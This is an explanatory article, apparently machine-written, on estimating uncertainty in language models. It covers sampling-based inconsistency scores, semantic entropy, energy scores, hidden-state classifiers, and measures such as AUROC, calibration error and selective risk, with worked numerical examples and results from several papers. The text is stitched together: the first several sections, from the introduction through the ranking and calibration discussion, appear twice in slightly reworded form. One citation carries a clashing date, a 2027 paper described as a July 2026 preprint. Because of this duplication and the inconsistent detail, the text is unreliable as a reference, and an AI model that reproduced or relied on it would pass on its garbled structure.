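# Self-consistency and energy-based signals for estimating uncertainty in language models

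## What an uncertainty signal has to do

Uncertainty estimation for language models assigns each answer a number that tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece, and it writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. Because the wording rarely reveals an error, researchers compute an *uncertainty signal* from the disagreement among several answers to the same question, from the raw scores behind each word, or from the network's internal activity, using a trained classifier. A program can then use the signal to decide when to withhold an answer, pass it to a person or look up the facts.

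Most of the published evidence concerns models whose weights anyone can download. These range from Gemma with 1 billion parameters, tested in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026), to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, tested in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text, which rules out some of the signals.

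### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Take the question "What is the capital of Italy?", an example from Minut and colleagues. The network passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long vector of numbers for every token, the *hidden state*. From the last hidden state it computes one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

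$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose a model had only three possible tokens to follow "The capital of Italy is", with invented logits of 9 for Rome, 6 for Milan and 2 for Sydney (a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens). The exponentials of these logits are about 8103, 403 and 7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.1%.

*Greedy decoding* picks the most probable token each time, so the same question normally gets the same answer. *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 2, the three probabilities become 79.8%, 17.8% and 2.4%, and Sydney is drawn about once in forty tries. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

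Older uncertainty measures for classifiers do not carry over directly to language models. A classifier produces one distribution over a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model produces a new distribution at every token, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out. The set of possible answers also has no fixed limit. "Rome", "It's Rome" and "The Italian capital is Rome" each take a share of the probability, although they are the same answer.

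Researchers also differ on what counts as an error. Minut and colleagues count any kind of mistake, including false facts, biased outputs and failures of common sense. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) target only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. In practice, tests compare each answer with a reference answer by matching strings or asking another model to judge. Kang and colleagues note that string matching often misses correct paraphrases and that a judge model has its own biases. The "right" and "wrong" labels in all the experiments are therefore somewhat noisy.

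### Three families of signal

An *inconsistency score* measures how much a model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question several times with sampling switched on. If a model is asked for the capital of Italy ten times and answers Rome four times, Milan three times and Turin three times, its score is higher than if it had answered Rome every time. Most versions try to compare meanings, so that "Rome" and "It's Rome" count as agreement. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, groups the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. One variant uses only the text, and they ran it on GPT-4 when OpenAI did not expose that model's token probabilities. Inconsistency scores require generating extra answers and comparing them.

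*Energy scores* start from the logits. Low energy means that the model favours the text. In the invented example, the token "Rome" has energy −9 and "Sydney" has −2. The softmax discards part of this information. For example, adding 10 to all three logits lowers every energy by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that logits keep some of the model's own uncertainty that post-softmax probabilities miss. Their method still needs several answers, which it groups by meaning. Minut and colleagues need only one answer. They compare the logit of "Rome" with a sum over the logits at the following step and call the difference spilled energy.

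To train an *error classifier*, a researcher lets the language model answer questions with known answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and stores the hidden states. The classifier is a small model, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state, that learns to predict the marks. For the Italy question, it would estimate the chance of error from the hidden state at the token "Rome". *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) defines the exact answer tokens as those whose change would make the answer right or wrong. In its tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a linear classifier did best when it read the hidden states at these tokens. Farquhar and colleagues caution that this sort of classifier assumes future questions will resemble its training questions.

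| Signal | What it reads | Answers generated per question | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency score | Text; some versions add token probabilities | Several, often five or ten | None |
| Energy score | Logits | One; several in some versions | None |
| Error classifier | Hidden states | Usually one | A training set |

Kang and colleagues call these levels of access black-box (text only), gray-box (text plus token probabilities or logits) and white-box (internal states as well). For anyone working with a commercial model, the access a signal requires can determine the choice before they compare accuracy.

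### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

A signal can be good in any of three ways, and being good in one doesn't guarantee the others. Here are six invented answers, each scored from 0 to 1 by two invented signals, A and B.

| Answer | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | right | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | right | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 5 | right | 0.40 | 0.04 |
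| 6 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.06 |

**Ranking** means giving wrong answers higher uncertainty values than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher value than a random right one. This equals the share of wrong-right pairs that the signal orders correctly, with ties counting as half. Two wrong answers and four right ones make eight pairs. Signal A gives answer 6 a higher value than all four right answers, and gives answer 4 a higher value than answers 1, 2 and 3 but a lower value than answer 5. It orders seven of the eight pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.875. Signal B orders all eight correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. A signal that gives every answer the same value has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

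**Calibration** is how closely a signal's values, read as probabilities, match the actual error rate. Two of the six answers are wrong, an error rate of 33%. Signal B ranks the answers perfectly but averages 3.5%, which understates the risk almost tenfold. Signal A averages 29%, much closer to the error rate, although it ranks the answers less well. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighted by bin size. With ten equal-width bins, all of signal B's values fall into one, and its ECE is about 0.30. Eusebi and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but cannot rank the answers.

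In real data too, the signal that ranks answers better can be the one with worse calibration. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The probability the model assigned to its own answer ranked better than a score that combined this probability with disagreement among samples (AUROC 0.838 against 0.786), but its calibration was worse (ECE 0.104 against 0.081). I would not rely heavily on the ECE figures.

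## What an uncertainty signal has to do

Uncertainty estimation for language models assigns a number to each answer a model gives, so that the number tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece, and it writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. The wording rarely reveals an error, so researchers compute an *uncertainty signal* from other evidence: the disagreement among several answers to the same question, the raw scores behind each word, or the network's internal activity, which is fed to a trained classifier. A program can then use the signal to decide whether to withhold an answer, pass it to a person, or look up the information.

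Most of the published evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) tests one of the smallest, Gemma with 1 billion parameters, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) tests models up to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text, so some of the signals can't be computed.

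### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Take the question "What is the capital of Italy?", an example from Minut and colleagues. The network passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long vector of numbers for every token, the *hidden state*. From the last hidden state it computes one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

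$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The capital of Italy is", with logits of 9 for Rome, 6 for Milan and 2 for Sydney. These numbers are invented, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of entries. The exponentials are about 8103, 403 and 7, so the probabilities are 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.1%.

A decoding method then picks a token from these probabilities. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token each time, so the same question normally gets the same answer. *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 2, the three probabilities become 79.8%, 17.8% and 2.4%, so sampling picks Sydney about once in forty draws. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

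Because of this loop, the older uncertainty measures for classifiers do not carry over directly. A classifier produces one distribution over a fixed list of labels, while a language model produces a new distribution at every token, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out. The set of possible answers also has no fixed limit, and probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Rome", "It's Rome" and "The Italian capital is Rome".

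Researchers also differ on what counts as an error. Minut and colleagues include any kind of mistake, including false facts, biased outputs and failures of common sense. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, target a narrower class they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed might have produced a different answer. In practice, tests compare each answer with a reference answer, either by matching strings or by asking another model to judge. Kang and colleagues note that string matching often misses correct paraphrases and that a judge model may be biased. The labels "right" and "wrong" are therefore somewhat noisy in all these experiments.

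### Three families of signal

A model sampled ten times on the question "What is the capital of Italy?" might answer Rome every time, or it might answer Rome four times, Milan three times and Turin three times. An *inconsistency score* measures how much the answers disagree. Most versions try to compare meanings, so that "Rome" and "It's Rome" count as agreement. Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. They ran a variant that needs only the generated text on GPT-4, at a time when OpenAI did not expose that model's token probabilities. Inconsistency scores require generating extra answers and comparing them.

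*Energy scores* are computed from the logits. The term comes from physics, and lower energy means that the model scores the text higher. In the invented example, the token "Rome" has energy −9 and "Sydney" has −2. The softmax discards part of this information. Adding 10 to all three logits lowers every energy by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that softmax probabilities miss some of the model's own uncertainty, so they use the logits instead. Their method still groups several answers by meaning, whereas the method of Minut and colleagues needs only one answer. It compares the logit of "Rome" with a sum over the logits at the following step, and the difference is called spilled energy.

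An *error classifier* is a small model trained to predict from a language model's hidden states whether its answer is wrong. To train one, a researcher has the language model answer questions with known answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and stores the hidden states. The classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state, then learns to predict the marks. For the Italy question, it would take the hidden state at the token "Rome" and estimate the chance of error. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that, in tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a linear classifier did best at the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that change whether the answer is correct when they are altered. Farquhar and colleagues caution that such a classifier assumes future questions will resemble its training questions.

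| Signal | What it reads | Answers generated per question | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency score | Text; some versions add token probabilities | Several, often five or ten | None |
| Energy score | Logits | One; several in some versions | None |
| Error classifier | Hidden states | Usually one | A training set |

Kang and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: black-box (text only), gray-box (token probabilities or logits as well) and white-box (internal states too). For anyone working with a commercial model, access can determine which signals are usable, regardless of their accuracy.

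### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

People want an uncertainty signal to score wrong answers higher than right ones, to give the true probability of error, and to keep working with one fixed cut-off. A signal can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. Here are six invented answers scored by two invented signals, A and B, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B |
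|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | right | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | right | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 5 | right | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.06 |

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty value than a random right one. It can be computed by comparing every wrong answer with every right one. Here, two wrong answers and four right ones make eight pairs. Signal A gives answer 6 a higher value than all four right answers, and gives answer 4 a higher value than answers 1, 2 and 3 but a lower one than answer 5. It ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.875. Signal B ranks all eight correctly and scores 1.0. A tie counts as half, so a signal that gives every answer the same value scores 0.5, which is chance.

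*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probability and the observed rate. Two of the six answers are wrong, an error rate of 33%. Signal B ranks the answers perfectly, but its average estimate of 3.5% understates the risk almost tenfold. Signal A averages 29%, which is much closer to the observed rate, although it ranks the answers less well. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. With ten bins of equal width, all of signal B's values fall into one bin, and its ECE is about 0.30. Eusebi and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy can have an ECE of zero even though it cannot rank the answers.

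One score can rank answers better than another yet be less well calibrated in real data as well. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The probability the model assigned to its answer ranked answers better than a score combining this probability with disagreement among samples (AUROC 0.838 against 0.786), but its calibration was worse (ECE 0.104 against 0.081). The calibration figures need some caution because the researchers first rescaled the raw scores to between 0 and 1 using the range of values in the test set, and the ECE partly reflects that rescaling.

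Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that an Anthropic model's probabilities were far off after training on human feedback, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three different evaluations. Rescaling a signal doesn't change its AUROC as long as the answers stay in the same order, so a signal that ranks answers well but gives the wrong probabilities may need only a rescaling, fitted on labelled answers. If a signal ranks answers no better than chance, this rescaling won't help it separate right answers from wrong ones.

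In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when the signal is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. With signal A and a threshold of 0.25, the system gives answers 1, 2 and 3, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is zero. At a threshold of 0.50, it gives five answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 83% and selective risk is 20%. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and selective risk equals the overall error rate of 33%.

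Eusebi and colleagues average the selective risk over all levels of coverage to get a single number, the area under the risk–coverage curve. Signal A scores 0.131 and signal B 0.089, where lower is better. Signal B ranks the answers perfectly but still scores above zero because the model gets two of the six questions wrong. The measure therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as the signal's quality, so comparing it across models can mislead.

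A fixed threshold also requires the signal's scale to stay the same across sets of questions. With a threshold of 0.045 on signal B, the system accepts exactly the four right answers. Suppose every value of signal B is ten times higher on another set of questions. AUROC is still 1.0 because the ranking is unchanged, but the lowest value is now 0.10, so the system refuses every question. A high AUROC alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a fixed threshold will work on new questions. We discuss later how to choose a threshold and what can be guaranteed about it.

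### Why uncertainty and error differ

All these measures score a signal by whether it finds errors, but most signals detect uncertainty, and a model can be sure and wrong. If bad training data had taught a model that the capital of Italy is Milan, all ten sampled answers would be Milan, and an inconsistency score would be at its minimum. This is a *self-consistent error*. Farquhar and colleagues use a medical question to distinguish it from an arbitrary error. When asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. Resampling exposes that mistake but not errors that a model has learned from common misconceptions, a limit that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

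A model can also be unsure, or look unsure, without making an error. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the asker means the country and Atlanta if they mean the state, and a model that knows both facts may split its samples evenly. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with another example, a request to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random would be right about three times in four. A model that understood the request perfectly could name a different composite number every time, so its samples would disagree even though all of them were correct.

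Researchers usually divide uncertainty into *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data could reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data and which more data could not reduce. In the entropy formula that Kang and colleagues give, total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric term and an epistemic term. The aleatoric term is the average spread of answers that remains when the model's parameters are known, and the epistemic term is the information that an answer would carry about those parameters. Someone with a single trained language model can only sample with the parameters fixed, so the spread they measure belongs to the term the formula labels aleatoric. Only experiments can show whether that spread also tracks missing knowledge.

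Eusebi and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by using multiple-choice questions, where varied wording and multiple valid answers are rarely a problem. This makes the measurement cleaner but leaves out the open-ended answers that people mostly want checked.

### The simple baselines

Any new signal has to beat a few cheap ones. *Sequence probability* multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, or equivalently adds their logarithms:

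$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $L$ its length in tokens. Low probability means high uncertainty. But longer answers tend to have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a total probability of only 36%. Many studies therefore divide the sum by $L$. For a multiple-choice question, the measure reduces to the softmax probability of the chosen letter.

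*Token entropy* also takes the alternatives into account. At one step it is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0.20 for the invented Rome, Milan and Sydney probabilities and would be 1.10 if all three were equally likely. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that token entropy and sequence probability both mix doubt about the meaning with doubt about the phrasing. A related baseline, the "naive entropy" of Farquhar and colleagues, is computed from the probabilities of whole answers and has the same problem.

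The remaining baseline is to ask the model whether an answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and take the probability of (A) as the signal, which they call P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, their models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, mostly gave poorly calibrated values near 50%. Adding worked examples improved calibration more than ranking. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers first improved its judgement on short answers, but this version uses several samples, as disagreement-based signals do, and so takes more compute. A simpler variant has the model state its confidence as a number. On GSM8K, the Llama model tested by Hobelsberger and colleagues stated an average confidence of 98.8% but answered 65% of questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.548.

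The strength of P(True) as a baseline varies widely between papers. Farquhar and colleagues, who gave the model worked examples and alternative answers, found an average AUROC of 0.698 over 30 combinations of task and model, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues measured 0.727 with Llama-3 8B, whereas Minut and colleagues measured 0.63 with a Llama-3 base model and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, with its instruction-tuned version. Differences in prompts, samples and marking could all contribute. A method that beats P(True) by a wide margin in one paper may therefore have a much smaller lead over another paper's P(True).

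## Measuring disagreement among sampled answers

To compute an inconsistency score, a program samples several answers to one question, decides which of them agree, and turns the agreement into a number. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Italy?" ten times, with Rome six times, Milan three times and Turin once. The largest group holds a share of 0.6. The entropy of the three groups is

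$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten identical answers would give an entropy of 0 whether right or wrong, which is why self-consistent errors escape this kind of score.

### From a majority vote to a confidence score

Researchers first used agreement among sampled answers to choose an answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many solutions from a model, each with its reasoning written out before the answer. They then ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. Different correct solutions usually end in the same number, while incorrect ones tend to end in different numbers. With 40 samples from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was also higher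 on problems where more of the samples agreed, so Wang and colleagues suggested using the share of agreeing samples to estimate uncertainty.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, turn this share into a score for one particular answer. The system produces an answer $y$, samples $m$ further answers $\tilde y_1, \dots, \tilde y_m$ to the same question, and computes the exact match rate:

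$$\mathrm{EMR}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[y = \tilde y_j]$$

If the ten answers above are the further samples, a displayed answer of Rome scores 0.6 and a displayed answer of Turin scores 0.1. Entropy, by contrast, gives one number for the whole question, whichever answer the user sees.

Vote share and entropy can also rank questions differently by difficulty. A split of six and four has the same vote share as a split of six, one, one, one and one, but the first has an entropy of 0.67 and the second 1.23, because entropy also depends on how the minority answers divide.

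### Deciding which answers agree

Exact matching counts "Rome" and "It's Rome" as different answers. Comparing overlapping words or numerical representations of the sentences allows more variation in wording, but also rates "The capital is Rome" and "The capital is Milan" as similar. Many methods therefore use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller network that takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

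Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) combined several of these comparisons in *SelfCheckGPT*, which they designed for longer text. They had GPT-3 write short biographies, sampled more versions of each one, and checked every sentence of the original against the new versions. A sentence gets a high uncertainty score if the new versions don't support it. Scoring each sentence separately is useful because a biography can be mostly right and still contain a false date.

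A related score, the non-contradiction probability, averages the NLI model's estimated probability that an answer does not contradict each of the other samples. Bouchard and Chauhan include it as a less strict alternative to exact matching. For example, a sample that says "a city in Italy" does not lower the score for "Rome", since both can be true.

Semantic entropy is stricter. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and it counts two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Rome" and "It's Rome" pass this test. "Rome" and "a city in Italy" fail, because the entailment runs only one way. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. If the entailment holds in both directions, the answer joins that group. If no group fits, it starts a new one. The score is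 then

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{C} P(C)\log P(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is the probability of group $C$. With only the text available, $P(C)$ is the share of samples in the group. With token probabilities available, the program can instead add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. In later tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. The models in these later tests answered in full sentences, which can be worded in many ways.

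The grouping may hardly matter for shorter answers. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows* (2026), tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured the share of ten samples that agreed with the model's greedy answer. Judging agreement with an NLI model gave an average AUROC of 0.793, and matching the cleaned-up strings gave 0.791. For answers of a few words, I would try string matching before adding a second model.

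### Measuring agreement on a graph

Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision on every pair of answers, even when the NLI model is unsure. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, avoid this by treating the answers as points in a graph, with a similarity $a_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 on the link between answers $i$ and $j$. Their simplest measure, Deg, is one minus the average similarity over all $K^2$ ordered pairs, where $K$ is the number of samples:

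$$U_{\mathrm{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}$$

If the similarity is 1 within each of the groups of six, three and one, and 0 between them, the sum is 36 + 9 + 1 = 46, so Deg is 1 − 46/100 = 0.54. This is also the chance that two answers drawn with replacement from the ten disagree.

Another of their measures, EigV, is a soft count of the groups. Let $A$ be the matrix of similarities and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums. EigV uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the normalised graph Laplacian, $I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$:

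$$U_{\mathrm{EigV}} = \sum_k \max(0, 1-\lambda_k)$$

The value is exactly 3 for the Rome, Milan and Turin groups. If the NLI model's scores showed some similarity between Milan and Turin, the value would fall below 3, without anyone having to decide whether the two answers belong in the same group.

### When one answer implies another

Two-way entailment also separates answers that differ only in detail. Suppose a model answers "When did Alexander Fleming discover penicillin?" with "1928" six times, "in the 1920s" three times and "in the early 20th century" once. All ten answers can be true together, but two-way entailment puts them into three groups, so semantic entropy is again 0.90.

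Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, a preprint from July 2026, propose a score called logical graph uncertainty (LGU) for such cases. The calculation starts with the same groups as semantic entropy and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from each group to every group it implies. Here "1928" points to both of the vaguer answers.
2. Keep only the groups that no other group implies, which are the most specific answers.
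3. Add to each remaining group the probability of everything it implies, and rescale the totals to sum to one.
4. Take the entropy of these totals and multiply it by one plus the share of remaining pairs that contradict each other.

In the penicillin example, only "1928" remains, so LGU is 0. If the tenth answer had been "1931", then "1928" would have probability 0.9 and "1931" would have 0.1. The entropy would be 0.33, and the contradiction between the two years would double it, giving an LGU of 0.65. Rome, Milan and Turin contradict one another and none implies another, so their LGU is twice the semantic entropy, or 1.80.

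I think step 3 is open to question. The answer "in the 1920s" may reflect the model's uncertainty about the year, yet the calculation counts it as support for 1928.

With Falcon-7B-instruct, LGU had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all four question sets. The largest gap was on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where LGU scored 0.752 and semantic entropy 0.681. LGU's lead over kernel language entropy, an earlier method that also uses graded similarities, was only 0.002 to 0.020, with error margins of about 0.04 to 0.05 on each figure. Across eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, LGU had the best value in roughly half of 96 comparisons. Its advantage over semantic entropy tended to be larger where more questions had answers that implied one another (correlation 0.57).

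All of this depends on the NLI model's judgements, which Dong and colleagues tested for logical coherence. When the model judged that one answer implied a second and the second implied a third, it also judged that the first implied the third in 97.0% of cases. Its judgements of contradiction were the same in both directions 92.8% of the time. These results are fairly good, but coherent judgements can still be wrong.

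### Number of samples, temperature and cost

The score is noisy when there are few samples. If a model's most likely answer has a 60% chance on each draw, its vote share has a standard error of 0.15 over ten samples and 0.08 over 40. Small samples also often miss rare answers. An answer with a 10% chance on each draw is absent from ten samples 35% of the time and from five samples 59% of the time. Small samples also produce many ties, because entropy based on group shares can take only seven different values with five answers.

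Temperature changes the score even when the model and question stay the same. With the earlier invented probabilities for Rome, Milan and Sydney, two random draws disagree about 9% of the time at temperature 1 and 33% of the time at temperature 2. At a temperature close to zero, nearly every sample is the same, so the score is almost uninformative. Kuhn and colleagues found that an intermediate temperature worked best. There is no standard setting. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, and Gabriel and Wang at 0.7. A threshold chosen at one temperature shouldn't be reused at another.

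Long answers need a different procedure because two paragraphs about the same person almost never entail each other in both directions. Each sample would form its own group, and the entropy would almost always be at its maximum. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. This makes the score usable on long text, but the number of model calls grows with the number of claims and the number of questions per claim.

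Measuring disagreement takes considerable computation even for a short answer. A system that shows the user a greedy answer and draws ten samples to check it generates eleven answers instead of one. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Comparing every pair of the ten sampled answers in both directions then takes 90 NLI checks. The group-by-group procedure needs fewer, such as 24 for the Rome example if the largest group comes first and the smallest last. Semantic Energy requires the same sampling, while a classifier trained to predict semantic entropy from hidden states needs the samples only during training.

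### How the scores compare

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) is one of the broadest recent comparisons. It tests 21 methods on Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The tasks are TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval (164 programming problems). When the models answered without reasoning first, Deg and EigV had the best average rank over seven measures of ranking, calibration and selective prediction. Sequence probability, which needs only one answer, came next.

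The average rank conceals large differences between models. These are some of the AUROC values on TriviaQA:

| Model | How it answers | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Directly | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3 4B | Directly | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Directly | 0.618 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Directly | 0.597 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
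| Qwen3 1.7B | After reasoning | 0.692 | 0.806 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3 4B | After reasoning | 0.654 | 0.862 | 0.882 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | After reasoning | 0.667 | 0.776 | 0.812 |

With direct answers, sequence probability outperforms semantic entropy by 0.09 on Qwen3 4B but underperforms it by 0.22 on Llama 3.2 3B, so the ranking of the two methods on one of these models doesn't hold for the other.

With reasoning, Deg rises from 0.757 to 0.882 for Qwen3 4B, while sequence probability falls from 0.847 to 0.654. Sequence probability may do worse because the probability of a long response depends heavily on how the model words its reasoning, which has little to do with whether the final answer is right. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives the agreement measures more material to compare. Across all their tests, reasoning improved the ranking measures by 16% for methods based on agreement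 and by 10% for methods that can work from a single response.

How well Deg works also depends on the type of task. With Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, it was close to chance for direct answers (0.518) and reached 0.872 after reasoning. On HumanEval, it was no better than chance for direct answers (0.483) or after reasoning (0.449). An NLI model trained on ordinary sentences is probably a poor judge of whether two programs agree, because programs that look different can do the same thing and a single wrong character can break a program. Running the programs and comparing their outputs would be a more natural test of agreement for code.

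With DeepSeek-V3, Deg reached only 0.573 on TriviaQA, far below its values for the small Llama models. Ou and colleagues also found that uncertainty estimates fell as models grew within the Qwen3 and Llama families. If larger models repeat both right and wrong answers more often, disagreement will catch fewer of their errors, but results from one large model are too little evidence to establish that this happens.

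A third graph measure in the study, Ecc, usually had an AUROC far below chance on TriviaQA, including 0.257 with Llama 3.2 1B. Reversing the score would raise that AUROC to 0.743, so the evaluation may have used the wrong sign. I wouldn't take Ecc's poor rank as evidence against it.

### Can one answer do as well as ten?

Sampling estimates a distribution that the model has, in part, already computed. At the first word of a direct answer, the model assigns a probability to every token it could begin with. Gabriel and Wang argue that for short factual questions this is where the model commits itself to a name or a date, so most of the uncertainty should already be visible there. They skip any opening punctuation or label such as "Answer:", take the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to one and compute the entropy $H$. Their confidence score is

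$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

which is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

The first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement among ten samples as judged by an NLI model, and needed about one eleventh of the computation for generation. Its lead was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so the safer conclusion is that the two performed about equally well. They also carried much of the same information. Their average correlation was 0.67, and combining them raised AUROC by only 0.021 over the first-token score alone.

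For the sampling method in this comparison, Gabriel and Wang used the share of samples that agreed with the greedy answer. They didn't test semantic entropy, sequence probability or P(True). The first token is also less informative when rival answers begin in the same way. For example, a model could assign a high probability to "John" while its probability is split between John Adams and John Quincy Adams. If the model reasons before answering, the first token of the response isn't the start of the answer.

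Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, keep the multiple answers but drop the judge of equivalence. They generate ten candidates with diverse beam search, a method that looks for several likely answers instead of drawing them at random. They then discard those with a probability below a threshold $\alpha$ and compute a score from the remaining $n$ answers, ordered from most to least likely:

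$$\mathrm{PRO} = -\log p_n - \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\log\frac{p_i}{p_n}$$

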